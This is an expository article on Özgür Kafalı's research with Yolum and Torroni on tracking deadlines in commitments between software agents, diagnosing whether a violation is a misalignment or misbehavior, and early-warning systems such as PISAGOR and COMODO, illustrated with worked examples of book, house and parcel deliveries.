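# Özgür Kafalı's work on monitoring and diagnosing commitment violations between software agents

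## Commitments between software agents and what counts as a violation

Özgür Kafalı is a computer scientist at the University of Kent who has studied what software agents can do when promises between them fail. A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organization and decides its own actions. A multiagent system is a group of such programs that interact, for instance by buying, selling and delivering goods. Between 2009 and 2018, Kafalı and a few co-authors, chiefly Pınar Yolum of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and Paolo Torroni of the University of Bologna, designed procedures that let an agent detect when a promise made to it is failing, find the cause and identify the agent responsible. The procedures use the same formal definition of a promise, called a commitment, and most use the same logic to track commitments as events come in.

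*Detecting Exceptions in Commitment Protocols*, by Kafalı and Yolum, gives an example in which a customer's agent pays a bookstore's agent for a book and expects delivery in three days. The bookstore passes books to a delivery company only in large batches, and this time it has too few orders to make up a batch, so the book does not arrive. Different vendors built the agents, so the customer has no guarantee about how the others will act. The contract between the bookstore and the deliverer is also private, so the customer cannot tell whether the bookstore never handed the book over or the deliverer failed to bring it. It can see only that it has paid and that the bookstore owes a delivery. The customer can ask the bookstore, but the bookstore may not want to discuss its other contracts, or may not know what happened. Kafalı and Yolum criticized earlier methods for checking such dealings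 because they assumed that every participant knew the whole protocol.

### What a commitment is

Identifying which agent failed requires an exact account of which agent owed what to whom. Kafalı uses an account that comes largely from Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University and later one of Kafalı's co-authors. Singh explains in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a commitment runs from one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. It has an antecedent, the condition that brings the promise into force, and a consequent, the thing promised. If the promise is unconditional, the antecedent is true from the start. The debtor violates the commitment if the antecedent comes true but the consequent fails to.

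The creditor need not be the one who benefits. In Singh's example, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, although the customer gets the package. Similarly, in the bookstore case, the deliverer is committed to the bookstore and the bookstore is committed to the customer, so the deliverer owes the customer nothing directly, even if the deliverer is why the book is missing.

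Singh separates this notion from an older one in artificial intelligence, where a commitment meant a single agent's attachment to a belief or a plan. When researchers turned to groups of agents in the 1980s, they tried to define commitments between agents in terms of shared beliefs and intentions. Singh, following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, rejects this approach and holds that a commitment can exist whatever the two agents believe or intend. When a merchant's agent sends a price quote, it commits the merchant to sell at that price, because that is what a quote means by the conventions of the trade, whatever the program intended.

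This choice is as much practical as philosophical. Nobody outside a company can inspect the beliefs of its purchasing software, and the software may not have beliefs at all. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, give the same reason for using commitments, which "abstract away from agent internals" and so let agents with entirely different designs work in one system. An observer who knows the commitments and sees the relevant events can check whether an agent has complied without inspecting its program. However, the observer cannot tell from a violation defined this way why the debtor failed.

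### The five states

Singh's definition has no clock in it. A promise with no deadline can stay unkept for ever without anyone being able to point to the day on which the debtor broke it, and Chesani and colleagues accordingly treat commitments of that kind as impossible to violate while the system is running. Kafalı's papers attach deadlines. In the notation of Kafalı and Yolum, in *PISAGOR*, a commitment has the form

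C(debtor, creditor, antecedent[tₐ], consequent[t꜀])

which means that if the antecedent comes true by time tₐ, the debtor is committed to making the consequent true by time t꜀. Their running example concerns a man called Bob, who wants his house refurbished before he sells it. A contractor needs the money in advance to buy materials. The commitment is C(contractor, Bob, funds[10], refurbished[30]): if Bob's payment is in the contractor's account by day 10, the house will be refurbished by day 30. At any moment this commitment is in one of five states.

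| State | Condition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | Neither antecedent nor consequent is true yet, and tₐ has not passed | The contractor has made the offer and Bob still has time to pay |
| Expired | tₐ has passed and the antecedent did not come true | Day 10 went by without payment, and the contractor owes nothing |
| Active | The antecedent came true by tₐ, the consequent is not yet true, and t꜀ has not passed | Bob has paid and the work is under way |
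| Fulfilled | The consequent came true by t꜀ | The house was ready by day 30 |
| Violated | The antecedent came true by tₐ, and t꜀ has passed without the consequent | Bob paid on time and on day 31 the house is not ready |

Bob's payment is a condition, not a promise, so if he never pays, the commitment expires without being violated. A contract that also obliges Bob to pay needs a second commitment with Bob as debtor. If the contractor finishes the house before the money arrives, the commitment moves directly from conditional to fulfilled. A violation is final, so if the builders finish late, on day 33, the commitment remains violated, and any compensation for the delay has to come from a further commitment.

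The definitions also don't specify who must do the work. In Bob's case, the contractor hires a builder. The contractor's commitment is fulfilled if the builder finishes on time and violated if the builder walks off the job, however careful the contractor was. Chesani and colleagues let whoever writes the rules choose between this reading and a stricter one in which only the debtor's own act counts. Their model also has a "canceled" state, which Kafalı and Yolum's scheme lacks, for a debtor that explicitly withdraws from a promise before the deadline. A commitment is violated in their model if the deadline passes before it is fulfilled or canceled.

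### How a program works out the state

To find the state of a commitment, an agent needs a procedure for working out what now holds from what has happened. Kafalı's papers from 2010 on take this procedure from a group of Italian researchers, Federico Chesani, Paola Mello, Marco Montali and Torroni. It is a version of the Event Calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed in 1986 for describing how events affect the state of the world (Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues, 2012, *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*).

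A fluent is a fact that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "the light is on". Rules define which events start a fluent and which end it. A fluent holds at time T if an earlier event started it and no event since then has ended it. The light therefore stays on until an event turns it off, without repeated reports that it is still on.

Chesani and colleagues represent the state of each commitment as a fluent. One layer of rules is the same for every contract. If an event makes the antecedent true while the commitment is conditional and the deadline has not passed, the commitment becomes active. If an event arrives while the commitment is active and the deadline for the consequent has passed, the commitment becomes violated. A second layer is specific to the contract and connects actual events to these operations. In Bob's case, the contractor's offer would create the commitment,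 a bank transfer would make "funds" true, and the completion of the building work would make "refurbished" true.

The program takes both layers and a dated list of events, and returns the state of every commitment over time. If the offer is made on day 1 and the transfer on day 7, the commitment is conditional from day 1 and active from day 7. The ordinary Event Calculus lends itself to answering a question by working backwards from it. Reactive Event Calculus (REC) is called "reactive" because it also works forwards, updating the states as each event arrives, as monitoring requires.

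A missed deadline is the absence of an event, but the rules only fire when an event occurs. If Bob's list has no events after day 7, nothing prompts the program to move the commitment from active to violated on day 31. Chesani and colleagues explain in a footnote that the system can set an alarm that counts as an event and goes off one instant after the deadline.

In their longest worked example, John signs a contract to rent a car from day 10 to day 20. A secretary, Marge, pays the $500 fee on day 9, which fulfills John's commitment even though he did not pay it himself. The car breaks down on day 13, so the agency owes John $200 at once and a replacement car by day 15. It pays the $200 on day 14 but does not bring the replacement until day 18. The late replacement is the first event after the missed deadline, so without an alarm the program would register the violation three days after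 it happened. The violation creates a new commitment to pay $20 for each day of delay, and the agency pays the $60 on day 30. The agency violates two commitments, one to replace the car within two days and one to keep John in a working car for the whole rental. It violated the second as soon as John reported the breakdown, whether or not anyone at the agency had been careless.

In an earlier paper, *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*, Chesani, Mello and colleagues describe REC's answers as "provably sound and irrevocable", meaning that they follow from the rules and that the program does not withdraw them because of later events. The 2012 paper adds a qualification for promises that leave something unspecified. If a husband has promised his wife to get some food for dinner, and buys pizza at time 20 and chicken at time 30, a complete reasoner first reports that the pizza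 fulfilled the promise and later offers the chicken as an alternative answer. REC lets the user decide whether to rule such cases out. The 2012 paper also notes that concrete applications had yet to appear after more than a decade of research on commitments, and attributes this to models that could not handle data and deadlines properly and to a lack of sound monitoring tools.

### Why two agents can get different answers

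The correctness of an irrevocable answer depends on the list of events behind it, and in Kafalı's setting the agents do not share a single list. In PISAGOR each agent runs its own REC engine. All the agents have the same general rules about commitments, but each has only the contract rules that concern it and the events it has observed. On day 25 of the refurbishment, Bob's engine has a payment on record and an active commitment from the contractor. The engine of Bob's estate agent, who had no part in that contract, has neither.

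That difference is harmless, and it protects the privacy of Bob's dealings. Problems arise when the debtor and the creditor of the same commitment have different lists. Suppose Bob orders the transfer on day 9 and the bank credits the contractor on day 11. If Bob's list dates the payment to day 9 and the contractor's dates it to day 11, Bob's engine will compute an active commitment, and after day 30 a violated one, while the contractor's will compute a commitment that expired after day 10. Neither engine has made an error. Kafalı and Torroni (2012), in *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions*, call this a misalignment and distinguish it from misbehavior, where the two agents agree on the commitment and the debtor has failed to honor it. Kafalı and Yolum give all agents the same general rules partly to prevent misalignments. Shared rules prevent disputes about what a late payment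 means, but the agents can still disagree about when the payment was made.

### The papers and their authors

Kafalı began this work as a doctoral student of Yolum's at Boğaziçi. The bibliographic listing *Özgür Kafali* dates their bookstore paper to 2009, while Kafalı's CV puts it under 2010, the year of the book version. They did not yet use REC in that paper and wrote their protocol in C+, another formal language for actions and their effects. Kafalı was a visiting researcher at Bologna from March to June 2010. That August, the proceedings of a workshop in Lisbon included *What Happened to My Commitment?*, by Kafali, Chesani and Torroni (2010), whose subtitle already mentions misalignment and misbehavior.

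Four publications with Torroni followed in 2011. Francesca Toni co-authored two of them, the workshop paper *Reasoning About Exceptions to Contracts* and a two-page conference abstract, *Collaborative Diagnosis of Exceptions to Contracts*. Kafalı and Torroni wrote the other two alone. These were *Social Commitment Delegation and Monitoring* and a short abstract, both about what happens when a debtor passes a promised task on to another agent. Kafalı and Torroni were also the only authors of the 2012 journal paper on exception diagnosis. Kafalı completed the doctorate that year with a thesis on reasoning about exceptions in commitment-based systems.

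Kafalı then worked at Royal Holloway, University of London, from August 2012 to December 2014, on a European project for diabetic patients, and at North Carolina State from May 2015 to December 2017. The journal received the PISAGOR paper, again written with Yolum, in May 2014, accepted it in May 2015, and printed it in 2016 with the North Carolina affiliation. PISAGOR makes its check before a violation occurs, by comparing an agent's situation with what the agent expects. *Comodo*, the last paper in the series, written with Torroni and published in 2018, returns to delegated commitments.

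By then Kafalı had moved to Kent as a lecturer, which the university's cyber security centre announced in *New lecturer joins School of Computing* (2018). The conference summary by Mahala, Kafali and colleagues (2024), *Toward a Normative Approach for Resilient Multiagent Systems*, still lists Kent as Kafalı's affiliation. In January 2026 Kafalı deposited the longer article it summarizes, *A normative approach for resilient multiagent systems* by Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues (2023), in Kent's repository.

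## Finding the cause after a commitment is violated

An agent can detect through monitoring that a commitment has been violated, but often only other agents have the records that explain why. In the procedure Kafalı and Torroni published in 2012, the creditor of the violated commitment questions the debtor. The debtor checks its own commitments and either answers or forwards the question to the agent it had relied on, whose answer comes back by the same route. If the diagnosis is misalignment, the answer includes a later version of the commitment, if one exists, for the creditor to adopt. If the diagnosis is misbehavior, the answer identifies the agent that failed. Kafalı and colleagues had already proposed a diagnosis algorithm and a realignment policy in 2010, also for a delivery process.

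Many diagnostic programs work from a list of known faults. Kafalı and Torroni considered this unworkable for independently built agents because nobody can foresee all the ways they will interact, so their procedure compares commitments instead. It needs no supervisor or shared record of events, but it assumes that every agent takes part when asked and answers honestly. It runs only after something has gone wrong, unlike an earlier proposal by Amit Chopra and Singh in which creditors send extra messages to prevent misalignments.

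### Comparing two commitments

The 2012 paper deals with commitments already in force. Each has a time window, such as "the store will deliver the book to the customer between day 3 and day 8". Two commitments are relevant to each other if the thing promised is the same in both, and the program requires the wording to match exactly. The method does not cover cases where a customer receives the wrong book.

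Relevant commitments can have different time windows. The table compares a window from t₁ to t₂ with an original window from t₃ to t₄, which is days 3 to 8 in the examples.

| Relation to the original | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover | t₁ ≥ t₃ and t₂ ≤ t₄ | Days 5 to 8 |
| Extension | t₁ < t₃ and t₂ > t₄ | Days 2 to 10 |
| Forward-shift | t₁ ≥ t₃ and t₂ > t₄ | Days 5 to 10 |
| Backward-shift | t₁ < t₃ and t₂ ≤ t₄ | Days 2 to 7 |

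The word "cover" may mislead, since the covering window is the narrower one. A debtor that delivers between days 5 and 8 has also delivered between days 3 and 8. Exactly one of the four relations holds for any pair of windows, because a window either starts before the original or does not, and either ends after it or does not. Kafalı and Torroni prove this by checking all 13 ways two intervals can lie relative to each other. For a missed deadline, only the end of the window matters. An extension and a forward-shift both give the debtor more time than the creditor expected.

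Commitments can also differ in their parties, because debtors delegate. A store that has run out of a book may get another store to take over its promise to the customer, becoming the customer's new debtor. More often the store remains bound to the customer, and a courier promises the store, as creditor, to deliver the book. Some earlier definitions recognized only the takeover. Kafalı and Torroni added the courier arrangement because it leaves a chain of commitments that a diagnosis can follow from one agent to the next. In *Diagnosing Commitments* (2011), they call it "implicit delegation" and list it among six types.

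A delegation is proper if its window falls within the window of the original commitment. If the store owes the customer a book by day 8 but gives the courier until day 10, the delegation is improper because the store can break its promise to the customer even if the courier keeps its promise to the store.

### What the questioned agent looks for

Suppose the customer's agent asks the store's agent about a violated commitment. The store's agent goes through its own commitments about the same delivery and applies six rules (Definitions 13 to 18 in the paper).

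| Definition | What the questioned agent finds | What it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | No relevant commitment at all | Misalignment, with no other version to propose |
| 14 | A version of the commitment that ends later and is still active or already fulfilled, and no delegation | Misalignment, proposing that version |
| 15 | A delegation that ends later than the violated commitment and is still active or already fulfilled | Misalignment, proposing the delegated commitment |
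| 16 | A violated commitment and no delegation | Misbehavior by the questioned agent |
| 17 | A delegation that ends later than the violated commitment and is itself violated | Misbehavior by the questioned agent |
| 18 | A delegation that ends no later than the violated commitment | It asks the agent to which it delegated and returns that agent's answer |

Definition 13 applies if, for example, the bank never told the store about the payment, so the store has no record of owing anything. Definition 18 applies if the questioned agent delegated the commitment early enough, and the search then moves one step along the chain. Each agent leaves out commitments that earlier agents have examined, so the search cannot loop. The search also never branches, because Kafalı and Torroni assume that an agent delegates a commitment to only one other agent. They left other cases, such as a store that divides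 an order between two couriers, to future work.

### Two late deliveries

Kafalı and Torroni describe two cases in which a customer buys a Harry Potter novel from an online store. The store commits to deliver the book within five days of the bank confirming payment, and the courier commits to deliver it within three days of the store's request. In both cases the customer pays on day 1, gets the bank's confirmation on day 3, expects the book between days 3 and 8, and receives it on day 10. The diagnoses differ even though the customer's agent records the same events in both cases.

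In Case I, the bank does not notify the store until day 5, so the store computes a window of days 5 to 10 for the same promise. The store sends its request to the courier on day 7, which makes the courier's window days 7 to 10. On day 9, the customer's agent detects a violation and asks the store about it. The store's version of the commitment is still active and ends later than the customer's. Definition 14 would apply if the store were making the delivery itself, but it has delegated the delivery to the courier, so Definition 15 applies. The courier's commitment is active and ends after day 8, so the store reports a misalignment and proposes the courier's window.

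The customer's agent then follows the realignment policy and replaces its violated commitment with a new one, which has the proposed window but the same debtor (the store) and creditor (the customer). It now expects the book between days 7 and 10, and the delivery on day 10 fulfills the new commitment. Kafalı and Torroni acknowledge that following the policy amounts to "an implicit acceptance of a delayed commitment fulfillment". They suggest that the customer could ask for money in return, but leave open who should get it when several agents along a chain have to accept a later date. The policy does not help after a verdict under Definition 13, because there is no other version to adopt.

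In Case II, the bank notifies the store on day 3, and the customer and store agree on a window of days 3 to 8. The store sends its request to the courier on day 5, which gives the courier days 5 to 8. When the customer's agent asks on day 9, the store finds that its commitment is violated but that it delegated properly, so under Definition 18 it asks the courier. The courier finds that its own commitment is violated and that it did not delegate further. Under Definition 16 it answers that it misbehaved, and the store relays this to the customer. Kafalı and Torroni use "misbehavior" for any failure to function correctly, and they leave the reasons for a failure outside the scope of their paper.

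### Is the verdict always correct?

Kafalı and Torroni claim that the procedure always terminates, that its verdicts are correct, and that it is deterministic, so the same records always produce the same verdict. Their argument for termination is short and convincing. A chain without loops can be no longer than the number of agents, and a loop ends when it reaches a commitment that an agent has already examined. They say the procedure is deterministic because the conditions of its six rules are mutually exclusive. They assert correctness without a detailed proof.

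Definition 12 sets the standard of correctness by giving the right verdict for an observer who can see every agent's records. Misalignment occurs when either the debtor has no record of the commitment, or the creditor's version is violated while the debtor's version ends later and is active or fulfilled. (The bracketed remarks beside the formulas swap the debtor and creditor, but the formulas agree with the surrounding text.) Misbehavior requires that the debtor and creditor both record the same commitment as violated, and that the debtor either did not delegate it or delegated it with too late a deadline.

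A small change to the book delivery example makes the rules conflict with this standard. Suppose the customer and store agree on days 3 to 8, as in Case II, but the store waits until day 7 to call the courier, whose window is then days 7 to 10. If the customer asks on day 9, the courier's commitment is still active and ends after day 8, so Definition 15 returns misalignment. If the customer asks on day 11 and nothing has arrived, the courier's commitment is violated and Definition 17 returns misbehavior by the store. On a plain reading of Definition 12, the verdict should be misbehavior by the store on both days, because the customer and store have identical versions of the promise, so nothing is misaligned, and the store delegated with too late a deadline.

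The store did nothing between day 9 and day 11 to change the verdict. If the courier delivers on day 10, the store is never at fault under the rules, even if the customer waits until day 11 to ask, because Definition 15 covers fulfilled delegations too. The error also harms a customer that follows the realignment policy on day 9, because that customer gives up a valid complaint and accepts the store's late date as though the two had merely kept different records.

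The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its introduction and closing discussion describe a delegation with a wrong deadline as misbehavior, but in an example of the realignment policy, the customer adapts to such a delegation. In their 2011 paper, Kafalı and Torroni held the delegating agent responsible in a similar case. A client asks a bank for a credit card on day 1, and the bank must deliver it by day 8. The bank waits until day 4 to confirm the request to the office that prints the card. The office prints it on day 7, within its three-day limit, and the courier then has until day 10 to deliver it. On day 9 the client has no card, although neither the office nor the courier has missed a deadline. Kafalı and Torroni conclude that the bank should have confirmed the request earlier. Under Definition 15, the verdict on day 9 would be misalignment.

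Applying the rules can also put the blame on an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose that in Case I, with the bank's late notice, the courier also loses the book and the customer first asks on day 11. The courier's commitment is violated, and it ended later than the customer's version of the store's promise, so Definition 17 returns misbehavior by the store. But the store gave the courier a window of days 7 to 10, within the days 5 to 10 that it believed it had. Under Definition 12, the store cannot be the culprit because the store and customer do not share a version of the violated commitment. The culprit is the courier, which broke a promise that both it and the store had on record.

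Both verdicts are wrong because, once the store has delegated, the rules compare the courier's window only with the customer's version of the promise. Checking the store's version as well would distinguish the two situations. A window of days 7 to 10 goes beyond a promise for days 3 to 8 but fits within a promise for days 5 to 10.

Kafalı and Torroni's procedure stops at the first fault it finds along the chain, so a misalignment between customer and store can hide a later failure by the courier. They defend this by arguing that every later exception can count as a consequence of the first. That is plausible when a late notice delays everything after it, but not when a courier loses a parcel for reasons unrelated to a slow bank. They therefore limit their claim that the procedure "finds the culprit" to cases with a single misbehavior and no misalignment.

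Kafalı and Torroni ran the two cases in j-REC, a tool that implements REC, with a separate copy for each of the four agents. These runs are the only practical evidence, and they show that the method works as a program on two lists of events that its designers wrote to illustrate it. The paper contains no data from real transactions and no measurements of running time.

### Giving reasons and rebuttals

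None of the six rules covers a dispute about whether the delivery took place. Suppose that in Case II the courier records a delivery on day 7, but the customer has no record of receiving the book. The customer's agent detects a violation on day 9 and asks the store, which passes the question to the courier. Definition 13 does not apply because the courier has a commitment. The other definitions do not apply because that commitment is fulfilled and its window ended on time. The courier therefore has no rule for answering, even though it has good grounds for an answer.

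Kafalı, Toni and Torroni (2011), in *Collaborative Diagnosis of Exceptions to Contracts*, had already sketched a framework that can handle such a dispute. They based it on assumption-based argumentation, a logic for drawing conclusions that later information may overturn. As Čyras, Fan and colleagues explain in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, an argument in this logic uses rules to derive a conclusion from assumptions. Every assumption has a contrary, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other depends on. An agent may, for instance, assume that a commitment is fulfilled if the thing promised is true, but it may not assume that the commitment is both fulfilled and violated.

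The agents exchange arguments through three moves. An agent uses "explain" to ask another why something is the case. The other agent replies with "justify", giving a reason why it is the case, or "rebut", giving a reason why it is not. In Kafalı and colleagues' example, the customer asks the bookstore to explain why the book has not been delivered, and the bookstore asks the deliverer the same question. The deliverer checks its surroundings and finds evidence that the book did arrive, such as a signature for it. It sends this evidence to the bookstore in a rebuttal, which the bookstore forwards to the customer.

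The 2012 procedure returns only a verdict, sometimes with a commitment or a culprit. Here the customer also gets the grounds for the answer and learns that its own belief may be wrong. A justification can also go further back than a missed deadline. One sample rule lets an agent argue that the book was not delivered because nobody paid for the delivery. The agents are supposed to agree on a justification before they turn to compensation, but each exchange ends with the justification or rebuttal. The two-page abstract does not describe what happens if the customer replies that the signature is not its own.

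*Reasoning about exceptions to contracts* (Kafalı, Toni and Torroni, 2011) is a workshop paper that extends the abstract. It applies the approach to a delivery process and reports results on the determinism of the diagnostic answers. The abstract had left time to future work. Its commitments have no deadlines, so its framework cannot represent Case I, in which the customer and the store disagree only about a date.

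## Checking commitments before they are violated

The 2012 procedure starts only after a deadline has passed, when the customer has already gone without the book. Kafalı also co-designed two systems that can check earlier. PISAGOR compares a user's situation on a given date with what the user expected by then. COMODO checks whether the deadlines agents set for their subcontractors fit the agents' own promises.

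### Problems without a broken promise

PISAGOR (short for "proactive software agent for monitoring interactions") is based on the idea that a user can have a problem even when nobody has broken a promise. Kafalı and Yolum (2011) had illustrated this in *A Distributed Treatment of Exceptions in Multiagent Contracts* with a customer who pays a merchant on Monday for delivery by Thursday. The merchant always delivers a day or two early, so the customer has reason to get in touch if nothing has come by Wednesday, even though the merchant still has a day left. In another version, a snowstorm closes the roads and the customer stops expecting the delivery on time. By Friday the merchant has violated the commitment, but the customer would learn nothing new from a warning. A program that checks only for violations would alert the customer in the second case but not the first.

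PISAGOR uses two descriptions of the world for a given date. The current state contains the facts and commitments the agent has on record, and the expected state contains what the agent thinks should hold by then. On day 25 of Bob's refurbishment, for example, the expected state might already contain a finished house, although the contractor's commitment is still active. An agent can also expect something unwelcome. A contractor who hears of a road accident, for instance, may expect materials to arrive late. PISAGOR warns the user if the current state is not "as good as" the expected one.

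### The as-good-as relation

Ordinary logic can determine whether one fact implies another, but these states also contain commitments. Kafalı and Yolum define the comparison through four axioms:

1. One fact is as good as another if it implies the other.
2. A fact is as good as a commitment if it implies the thing promised and the deadline has not passed. If Bob expected the builders to be still at work and finds the house finished, he is better off than he expected.
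3. A fulfilled commitment is as good as the thing promised. An active or violated commitment is as good as its antecedent, because it could not have reached that state otherwise. If the contractor has violated its commitment, for example, Bob must have paid.
4. One commitment is as good as another if the creditor gets at least as much for doing no more, no later, and the first commitment is in at least as good a state. An active or violated commitment is also as good as another commitment if its antecedent implies what the other promises.

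A current state is as good as an expected state if it contains something as good as each item in the expected state. The relation is not symmetric, since a finished house is as good as an active commitment to finish it, but not the reverse.

The axioms are based on a ranking from the creditor's point of view, in which a violated commitment is worst, an active one is better and a fulfilled one is best. Having the thing promised counts the same as a fulfilled commitment, and not having it counts the same as a violated one. Kafalı and Yolum say an agent needs to act if it expected something about an outcome, such as the refurbishment, and the current state contains either nothing about that outcome or something that ranks lower. They compare item by item instead of adding up values, so that a gain in one transaction cannot offset a loss in another.

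### Selling Bob's house

PISAGOR derives expectations from commitments. When Bob's agent records a new commitment, it adds expectations that the antecedent and the consequent will hold by their deadlines. If it already has the same expectation, it changes the date only if the new one is earlier. On each expected date, it compares the expected state with the current one and tells Bob to act if something is missing.

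Kafalı and Yolum tested these rules on a version of the house sale that gives the contractor later deadlines than the earlier example. On day 1, the estate agent offers to sell the house by day 60 if Bob has it refurbished by day 30. Bob's agent now expects the refurbishment by day 30 and the sale by day 60. On day 3, the contractor offers to refurbish the house by day 45 if Bob pays by day 15. Bob's agent adds an expectation about the payment but keeps day 30 for the refurbishment, because day 45 is later.

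Bob pays on day 10, so the check on day 15 finds nothing wrong. On day 30 the house is not ready, and PISAGOR warns him. The contractor is not in breach, because its deadline is day 45, and it finishes the work on day 40. In a second run, the two offers arrive in the opposite order. Bob's agent first expects the refurbishment by day 45, moves the date to day 30 when the estate agent makes its offer, and gives the same warning on day 30.

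If the house is not ready by day 30, the estate agent's commitment expires and the agent no longer owes Bob a sale. Looking for violations would not have revealed this problem, because neither the contractor nor the estate agent violates anything. But a warning on day 30 leaves Bob few options. Kafalı and Yolum suggest that he arrange a quicker refurbishment, yet their sample rule for such a new commitment sets its deadline on the day of the warning.

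The clash between day 30 and day 45 was visible on day 3, a week before Bob paid. Bob's agent compared the two dates that day to decide which one to keep, but the rules do not trigger a warning when the dates differ. The warning therefore comes before any violation but does not predict the missed expectation. Kafalı and Yolum list prediction as future work. They suggest that agents could compare their expectations, so that a contractor waiting for materials could learn that the supplier already expects a delay.

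Two related methods do look ahead, but neither would have helped Bob much. *Detecting Conflicts in Commitments* (Günay and Yolum, 2011) looks for pairs of commitments that cannot both be kept. In its example, a rental agent with one car offers it to two customers for overlapping days. The program reports a possible conflict when the agent makes the offers on day 1, while tracking each commitment separately would reveal nothing before day 6. Bob's two commitments can both be kept, because a contractor that finished by day 30 would satisfy both. *GOSU* (Kafalı, Günay and Yolum, 2014) searches possible future actions to see whether an agent's commitments can still achieve a goal. One successful path is enough, so a contractor that might finish by day 30 would probably pass that check too.

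PISAGOR's rules also cover less than the idea behind them. They take dates only from commitments and can only move them earlier, so they cannot use a merchant's habit of delivering early to tighten an expectation, or news of a snowstorm to loosen one. Those two examples, from 2011, would need expectations from some other source. Kafalı and Yolum do not cover misalignments or promises to maintain something, such as keeping the house in good condition for two years.

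### What the PISAGOR theorem proves

In Theorem 2 of the PISAGOR paper, Kafalı and Yolum claim that the warnings are sound and complete, meaning that the current state fails to be as good as the expected state exactly when the agent needs to act. They define "needs to act" through their ranking, so the theorem shows that two of their own definitions agree. The theorem, which the day-30 warning satisfies, is not evidence that people would find the warnings useful or timely.

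This agreement does not extend to conditional commitments, which the ranking leaves out and the proof does not cover. Suppose Bob could pay as late as day 35 and had not yet paid on day 30. An offer to refurbish the house is worse than a finished house, but the definition of needing to act does not cover this case.

The proof also assumes that each state contains only one item about each outcome. Suppose a contractor with a deadline of day 30 finishes on day 33, and Bob expected the house by day 40. On day 40 his current state contains both a finished house and a violated commitment. The house meets his expectation, so the state passes the as-good-as test. But the violated commitment ranks below what he expected, so under the definition he needs to act. PISAGOR uses the as-good-as test and would rightly report no problem.

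The practical evidence consists of the two runs of the house sale, on lists of events that Kafalı and Yolum wrote themselves.

### Deadlines passed on to other agents

Kafalı and Torroni (2018) compare deadlines directly in *COMODO*, looking at a commitment together with its delegations. A delegation can concern the antecedent as well as the consequent. The table lists the six kinds of delegation they identified in 2011. In the examples, Amazon has promised to deliver to a customer in return for payment.

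| Kind of delegation | New commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit | The courier UPS promises the customer to deliver and takes Amazon's place |
| Implicit | UPS promises Amazon to deliver, and Amazon remains bound to the customer |
| Antecedent | A bank promises the customer to make the payment |
| Inverse explicit | The customer promises UPS a fee if UPS delivers |
| Inverse implicit | Amazon promises UPS a fee if UPS delivers |
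| Inverse antecedent | The customer promises the bank something in return for making the payment |

In the three inverse kinds, the third agent has a reason to do the task but no obligation to do it.

As before, a delegation is improper if its time window does not fit within the original one. An improper delegation does not always lead to a violation. If Amazon owes a delivery by hour 45 and gives UPS until hour 50, UPS may still deliver by hour 45. An agent can therefore detect the risk while there is still time to prevent a violation.

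In Bob's case, the estate agent's promise depends on refurbishment by day 30, but the contractor has promised Bob to do it by day 45. The contractor's commitment is an antecedent delegation of the estate agent's, and it is improper because its deadline is 15 days too late. Bob's agent had both commitments on record on day 3, so COMODO's comparison could have revealed the conflict that day.

An agent can check many delegations by comparing two commitments at a time. If a courier passes a delivery on to a second courier, comparing each new deadline with the one before it is enough, because all the commitments concern the same delivery. When one task has to wait for another, the agent has to consider more than two commitments together. For example, UPS may promise to deliver within 24 hours of packaging, while Amazon's packaging office promises to package the order by a certain hour. UPS's deadline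 is not fixed until the order is packaged. Kafalı and Torroni call the office's commitment a causal delegation of Amazon's promise to the customer, linked to it through UPS's commitment. To check such a chain, an agent adds the time allowed for delivery to the time of packaging and compares the result with Amazon's own deadline.

### How the agents question each other

No agent sees all the commitments, so a check may have to pass from one agent to the next. It can start at any time, including well before a deadline. The agent that starts it looks up the commitment in its own records and proceeds by what it finds:

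- If it finds improper delegations, it reports them.
- If it finds a proper delegation, it asks the agent that took on the task to check further, and then continues with any other delegations.
- If it finds no delegations and is the creditor, it asks the debtor.
- If it finds no delegations and is the debtor, it reports that it found nothing.

An agent that receives a question follows the same steps and sends back the result. Unlike the 2012 procedure, COMODO can follow several branches. For example, if Amazon has promised both a discount and a delivery, one agent may be responsible for the discount and another for the delivery.

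COMODO checks only for incompatible deadlines. If UPS has a compatible deadline but loses the parcel, the check finds nothing, so an empty result does not mean that the delivery is on its way.

### Next-day delivery

Kafalı and Torroni work through an example of next-day delivery, measuring time in hours. Amazon must deliver between 12 and 36 hours after payment. The office must package the order between 6 and 24 hours after Amazon confirms it, and UPS must deliver between 6 and 24 hours after packaging. The table shows their first run and a corrected version of their second.

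| | First run | Repaired run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer pays | 12 | 12 |
| Amazon's delivery window | 24 to 48 | 24 to 48 |
| Amazon confirms the order | 17 | 13 |
| Office's packaging window | 23 to 41 | 19 to 37 |
| Office packages the order | 30 | 19 |
| UPS's delivery window | 36 to 54 | 25 to 43 |

In the first run, UPS can deliver at hour 54 and keep its promise to Amazon, but Amazon will have broken its promise to the customer six hours earlier. The office has also kept its promise. The credit-card case that Kafalı and Torroni published in 2011 has the same pattern.

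The customer's agent knows only Amazon's promise and has no delegations on record, so it asks Amazon. Amazon's agent finds that the commitments of UPS and the office are improper delegations and reports them. It can do this at hour 30, when the packaging sets UPS's deadline and 18 hours remain before Amazon's own. Amazon could still ask UPS to deliver sooner then, unlike Bob on day 30.

In the repaired run, UPS's window lies within Amazon's, so the delegation to UPS is proper. Kafalı and Torroni put the packaging at hour 16 in this run, but the office's window does not open until hour 19. Packaging at hour 16 would also let UPS deliver from hour 22, before Amazon's window opens at hour 24, which would make the delegation improper by their definition. Packaging at hour 19 makes the delegation proper, as they intended.

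They conclude from the first run that Amazon should have confirmed the order earlier or set UPS a tighter deadline. Confirming earlier would help, but it cannot guarantee next-day delivery. Even if Amazon confirms as soon as the customer pays at hour 12, the office can take until hour 36 and UPS until hour 60. The repaired run succeeds because the office packages the order at the first opportunity.

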